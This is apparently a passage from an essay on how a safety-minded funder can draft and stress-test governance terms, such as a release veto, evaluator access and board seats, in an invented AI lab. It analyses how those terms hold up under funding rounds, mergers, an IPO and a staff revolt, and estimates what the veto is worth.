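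The company also has to be able to carry out any smaller step. Ben & Jerry's directors tried narrowing Zinger's licence before they ended it, but he could not legally comply. A lab's guardians could sensibly start by delaying one release for 30 days and giving their reasons in writing. They would learn whether managers obey, how staff react and which investors object, and they would still be able to dismiss the chief executive.

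## Testing a set of terms before signing: a worked example

OpenAI's directors learned how much power they had only when they used it. Before signing, a funder can learn much about its own future power by asking six questions about each term a lab offers. Outsiders can use the same questions to judge whether the lab's safeguards are real.

1. **Who holds the power?** There should be a person who could act on it tomorrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how a lab can have a procedure without one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 75 per cent for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and zero for naming who is responsible for each risk.
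2. **Who can remove it, and by what vote?** The funder should count the votes as they will stand several funding rounds later, and look for indirect routes such as mergers.
3. **Who can enforce it?** Somebody needs the right to sue, the money to do it, and a remedy that arrives before the model does.
4. **What does the holder get to see, and when?** The answer should list the documents and say how many days before a release they arrive.
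5. **What does using it cost the holder?** The cost may include share value, legal fees and friendships.
6. **Has anyone used it or rehearsed it?** If nobody has, nobody knows whether the managers will obey.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a useful standard for the answers. They want a named person, a date, a number somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A lab that has done neither should admit it, which they think is worth more than an account of its procedures. For the number, they would rather count decisions that changed after a challenge than count stops, because frequent stops can mean either careful supervision or careless work earlier on.

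### The lab and its five terms

Alder is an invented AI lab, a Delaware public benefit corporation with five directors. A safety funder that gives away $100 million a year paid $30 million for a quarter of it. After three more funding rounds the funder owns 13.6 per cent, as in the earlier example, and it has five terms:

- **A board seat**, under a voting agreement among the shareholders, for as long as it owns at least 12.5 per cent.
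- **A written purpose** in the charter, to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit.
- **A golden share** with a veto over the release of any model that Alder rates above "high" on its own risk scale. Alder issued it as preferred stock.
- **Evaluator access**, a contract that gives an outside testing organisation 30 days with each new model before release.
- **A buy-back right**, which makes Alder buy the funder's shares after a serious breach, at the original price or the market value, whichever is higher.

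On paper, this is far more than Open Philanthropy got from OpenAI for the same sum, but several answers are already poor. Alder's own staff assign the risk rating, so the funder can veto a model only if the managers first admit that it is dangerous. The funder has not decided which of its people would use the veto, and nobody has rehearsed stopping a model. The funder's shares in Alder are worth about $1.4 billion at the $10 billion valuation that Alder is about to reach, so stopping a popular model could cost the funder more than a year's giving.

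The question of who can remove each term takes longer to answer, because it depends on what happens to the company.

### Four events

The example tests the same package of terms against four events, each considered separately. In the first, an investor values Alder's existing shares at $10 billion and offers to buy $1.1 billion of new ones, on condition that the funder waives its veto. In the second, the funder blocks a release, and 400 of Alder's 500 staff threaten to follow the chief executive to a rival. In the third, Alder merges into a new company that a cloud provider controls. In the fourth, Alder goes public.

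| Term | $10 billion round | Staff threaten to leave | Merger | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Ends, because the funder's stake falls to about 12.2% | Stays, with one vote in five | Ends with the voting agreement | Ends with the voting agreement |
| Written purpose | Stays | Stays, but doesn't bind the rival | Ends unless the new charter repeats it | Stays, and becomes cheaper to sue over |
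| Golden share | Ends, with or without the funder's signature | Stays, but covers only Alder's models | Ends, because the veto doesn't cover mergers | Ends, because preferred stock converts |
| Evaluator access | Stays | Stays, but covers only Alder's models | Stays for Alder's models, not the new owner's | Stays |
| Buy-back right | Stays, at a price above what the round raises | Stays, and returns at least $30 million if Alder can pay | Probably ends, because the old shares no longer exist | Stays, but the funder can now sell to anyone |

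The golden share would fail in the funding round because the other investors could convert it into common stock even if Alder's funder refused to sign the waiver. Under NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, the standard venture charter, an agreed majority of the preferred holders can convert all the preferred stock into common stock at any time. The charter's notes cite a 2012 case in which an investor could not stop such a conversion despite having a veto over changes to its own rights. The other investors would also lose their preferred rights, but those matter little in a lab worth $10 billion, and Alder could issue them new preferred stock in the same round.

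The merger does the most damage. Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, found that early investors probably could not block a merger that would cut their holding from about 29 per cent to 7, because their vetoes did not expressly cover mergers. Alder's funder might also have to vote for the deal. NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2024) includes an optional drag-along clause, which obliges every shareholder to support a sale once specified groups have approved it. If a shareholder votes contrary to the agreement, or doesn't vote within five business days of the company's request, someone else can vote its shares.

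The staff's threat doesn't take away any of the funder's legal rights. Alder still can't release the blocked model, but the 400 could build a similar one at the rival, where the funder has no rights. The staff wouldn't necessarily side with the chief executive. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. But a slowdown that applies to every company is easier to support than an outsider's veto over your own.

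After an IPO, the Delaware Code requires a shareholder to hold only $2 million of shares to sue the lab over its purpose. The funder could therefore sell nearly all of its stake, which would remove most of its conflict of interest, and keep a few million dollars' worth so that it could still sue.

### The price of a waiver

Suppose the funder had closed the conversion loophole, so the investor needs the funder's signature. The investor will value Alder at $10 billion without the veto, but 5 per cent less with it. Removing the veto is therefore worth $500 million to the existing shareholders. The funder would gain $68 million of that through its own shares, and the others would gain $432 million.

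The other shareholders could offer the funder up to $432 million for its grants and still gain. If the funder refused the best possible offer, it would give up $500 million in all, or five years of its giving. That amount would grow with the lab's success. At a valuation of $100 billion, the same 5 per cent would be $5 billion, or 50 years of giving.

Nobody knows whether 5 per cent is the right figure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status alone could make some investors discount Anthropic's stock. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news that Anthropic was delaying its next model and would wait 14 days before using new models to improve their successors. Investors may dislike a delay more if an outsider can impose it.

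Whether to refuse the money depends on how likely the veto is to prevent a disaster. Suppose the funder makes these estimates:

- There is a 40 per cent chance that Alder will one day want to release a model that would cause a disaster.
- If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the funder will refuse consent.
- If the funder refuses, there is a 50 per cent chance that Alder will obey or that a court will make it.
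- If Alder holds the model back, there is a 20 per cent chance that no rival will soon release something just as dangerous.

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

So the veto has a 2 per cent chance of preventing the disaster. If a dollar of the funder's grants does a dollar's worth of good, it should turn down $500 million only if the disaster would do more than $25 billion of harm ($500 million ÷ 0.02). A pandemic engineered with a model's help could easily do more than that, but a wave of online fraud might not. These percentages are guesses, and halving any one of them doubles the threshold. Still, a funder needs at least rough estimates to know what the veto is worth.

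### What to decide before anyone asks

The investor will probably set a deadline of a few weeks, and the founders will call every day. Before it signed the original deal, the funder should have decided how it would respond, starting with whether it would sell the veto at all.

There is a good case for a charter rule against selling waivers of the veto. A funder that could sell a waiver for $400 million would have a reason to threaten vetoes it didn't believe in, and investors who feared this would pay even less for the shares. A ban would give up money that could fund a lot of safety research, but managers who know they can't buy a waiver have more reason to make the model safe. The charter could still let the funder exchange the veto for another safety commitment. For instance, the funder might accept a right to delay any release by 60 days, together with a duty on Alder to publish its test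 results.

The funder also needs to decide how much it can afford to lose. If its refusal made the round collapse and halved Alder's value, the funder's shares would lose about $680 million. A funder that has already promised that money to its grantees will find it very hard to refuse. The funder should name the person who will answer the investor and a deputy, and set aside money for a lawsuit, such as $10 million, a tenth of a year's giving.

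The funder should tell the founders all this in writing, so they can warn new investors before anyone makes an offer that depends on a waiver.

### Revising the package

The founders won't strengthen the terms for nothing. The funder can offer to give up the buy-back right, since it mostly returns money that the funder could get by selling its shares to someone else. It can also narrow the veto to models that fail the outside evaluators' tests, which takes the decision away from Alder's own risk scale and gives investors a clearer idea of what might happen. In return, it asks for these changes:

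- The golden share moves to a separate charity that owns no other shares in Alder and has its own money for lawyers. The share never converts into common stock.
- Alder can't change the share's rights without the charity's consent, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Those words preserved the investors' vote in Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*. Anything Alder does without a required consent is void.
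- The golden share also elects one director, so the seat no longer depends on the funder's stake or on the voting agreement.
- Alder needs the charity's consent to drop its purpose, and reports on it publicly every year, which Delaware law lets a charter require.
- The evaluators' contract covers Alder's parent, subsidiaries and successors, and sets a payment for each model that Alder releases untested.

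According to the notes to the standard charter, Delaware courts have declined to weigh fairness when a contract makes a forbidden act void from the start. Companies can sometimes ratify a defective act afterwards, according to the same notes, so the charter should also require the charity's consent to ratification.

The veto also needs a procedure. The charity's chair can hold a release for 30 days after the evaluators deliver their results, and a longer hold needs a vote of the charity's whole board. The charter identifies the chair by office, and Alder's website names the person who holds it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for a government-backed project, in which longer pauses need more senior approval and a single contact carries out the order to stop.

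*The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that most rules for stopping an AI system almost entirely neglect the evidence needed to restart it. Without a restart rule, Alder's investors would fear an endless delay, and the charity would face daily arguments about when to give in. Alder's charter could let the release go ahead once the evaluators report that the model passes the tests it had failed.

Once a year, the charity picks an ordinary release and orders it stopped as a rehearsal, and an observer times how long Alder and its cloud partners take to comply. A two-day rehearsal would be a small burden on Alder and might reveal, for example, that a partner can keep selling the model after Alder has switched it off.

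The same four events now go differently:

| Term | $10 billion round | Staff threaten to leave | Merger | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Stays at any stake | Stays | The new company must create the same seat | Stays |
| Written purpose | Stays unless the charity agrees to drop it | Stays, but doesn't bind the rival | The new company must adopt it | Stays |
| Golden share | Stays unless the charity waives it | Stays, but covers only Alder's models | The new company must issue the same share, or the merger is void | Stays, since it never converts |
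| Evaluator access | Stays | Stays, but covers only Alder's models | Extends to the new company's models | Stays |

The revision helps most with the merger and the IPO, where the old terms failed because of their wording. It does much less to keep the staff, though some might stay because they would be reacting to an outside organisation's test results and not just to the funder's opinion. Alder may also lose the investor, or a buyer who won't accept the charity's share. The founders should understand this when they sign, because they will resent it later if they don't.

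If the new wording raises the chance that Alder obeys from 50 to 90 per cent, the veto's chance of preventing a disaster rises from 2 to 3.6 per cent. The smallest harm that would justify refusing $500 million then falls from $25 billion to about $14 billion.

### What no drafting fixes

A holder may be unwilling to act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Alder's charity has no shares to lose, which should help. But its directors may like the founders, doubt the test results, or not want to put 500 jobs at risk. If they refused consent only one time in four, the revised veto would have a 1.8 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, slightly less than the badly drafted original.

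Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording and reviewing an overseer's decisions not to act. This would make timid directors easier to spot, and the charity could replace them. The funder can also choose people who have already said no to someone powerful and suffered for it. But nobody can be sure how a director will behave when most of a company is angry with them.

Rivals are an even bigger problem, because a contract with Alder doesn't bind anyone else. In the calculation, an 80 per cent chance that a rival soon releases something just as dangerous cuts the veto's value by four-fifths. One partial answer, also from Rosenbacke and colleagues, is a stop that takes effect only after a set number of labs have signed up to it, much as a treaty comes into force once enough countries ratify it. Alder's managers could then not complain that they alone would lose ground, but the funder has no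 way to make the other labs sign.

Even a wait that applied to every company might gain little time. Amodei has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

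Alder's veto can still do a lot of good if Alder is well ahead in some dangerous ability, such as designing viruses. A six-month delay would then keep that ability from everyone, which may allow enough time to prepare defences. If three other labs are about to release similar models, the same delay will protect almost nobody and cost Alder's shareholders just as much.
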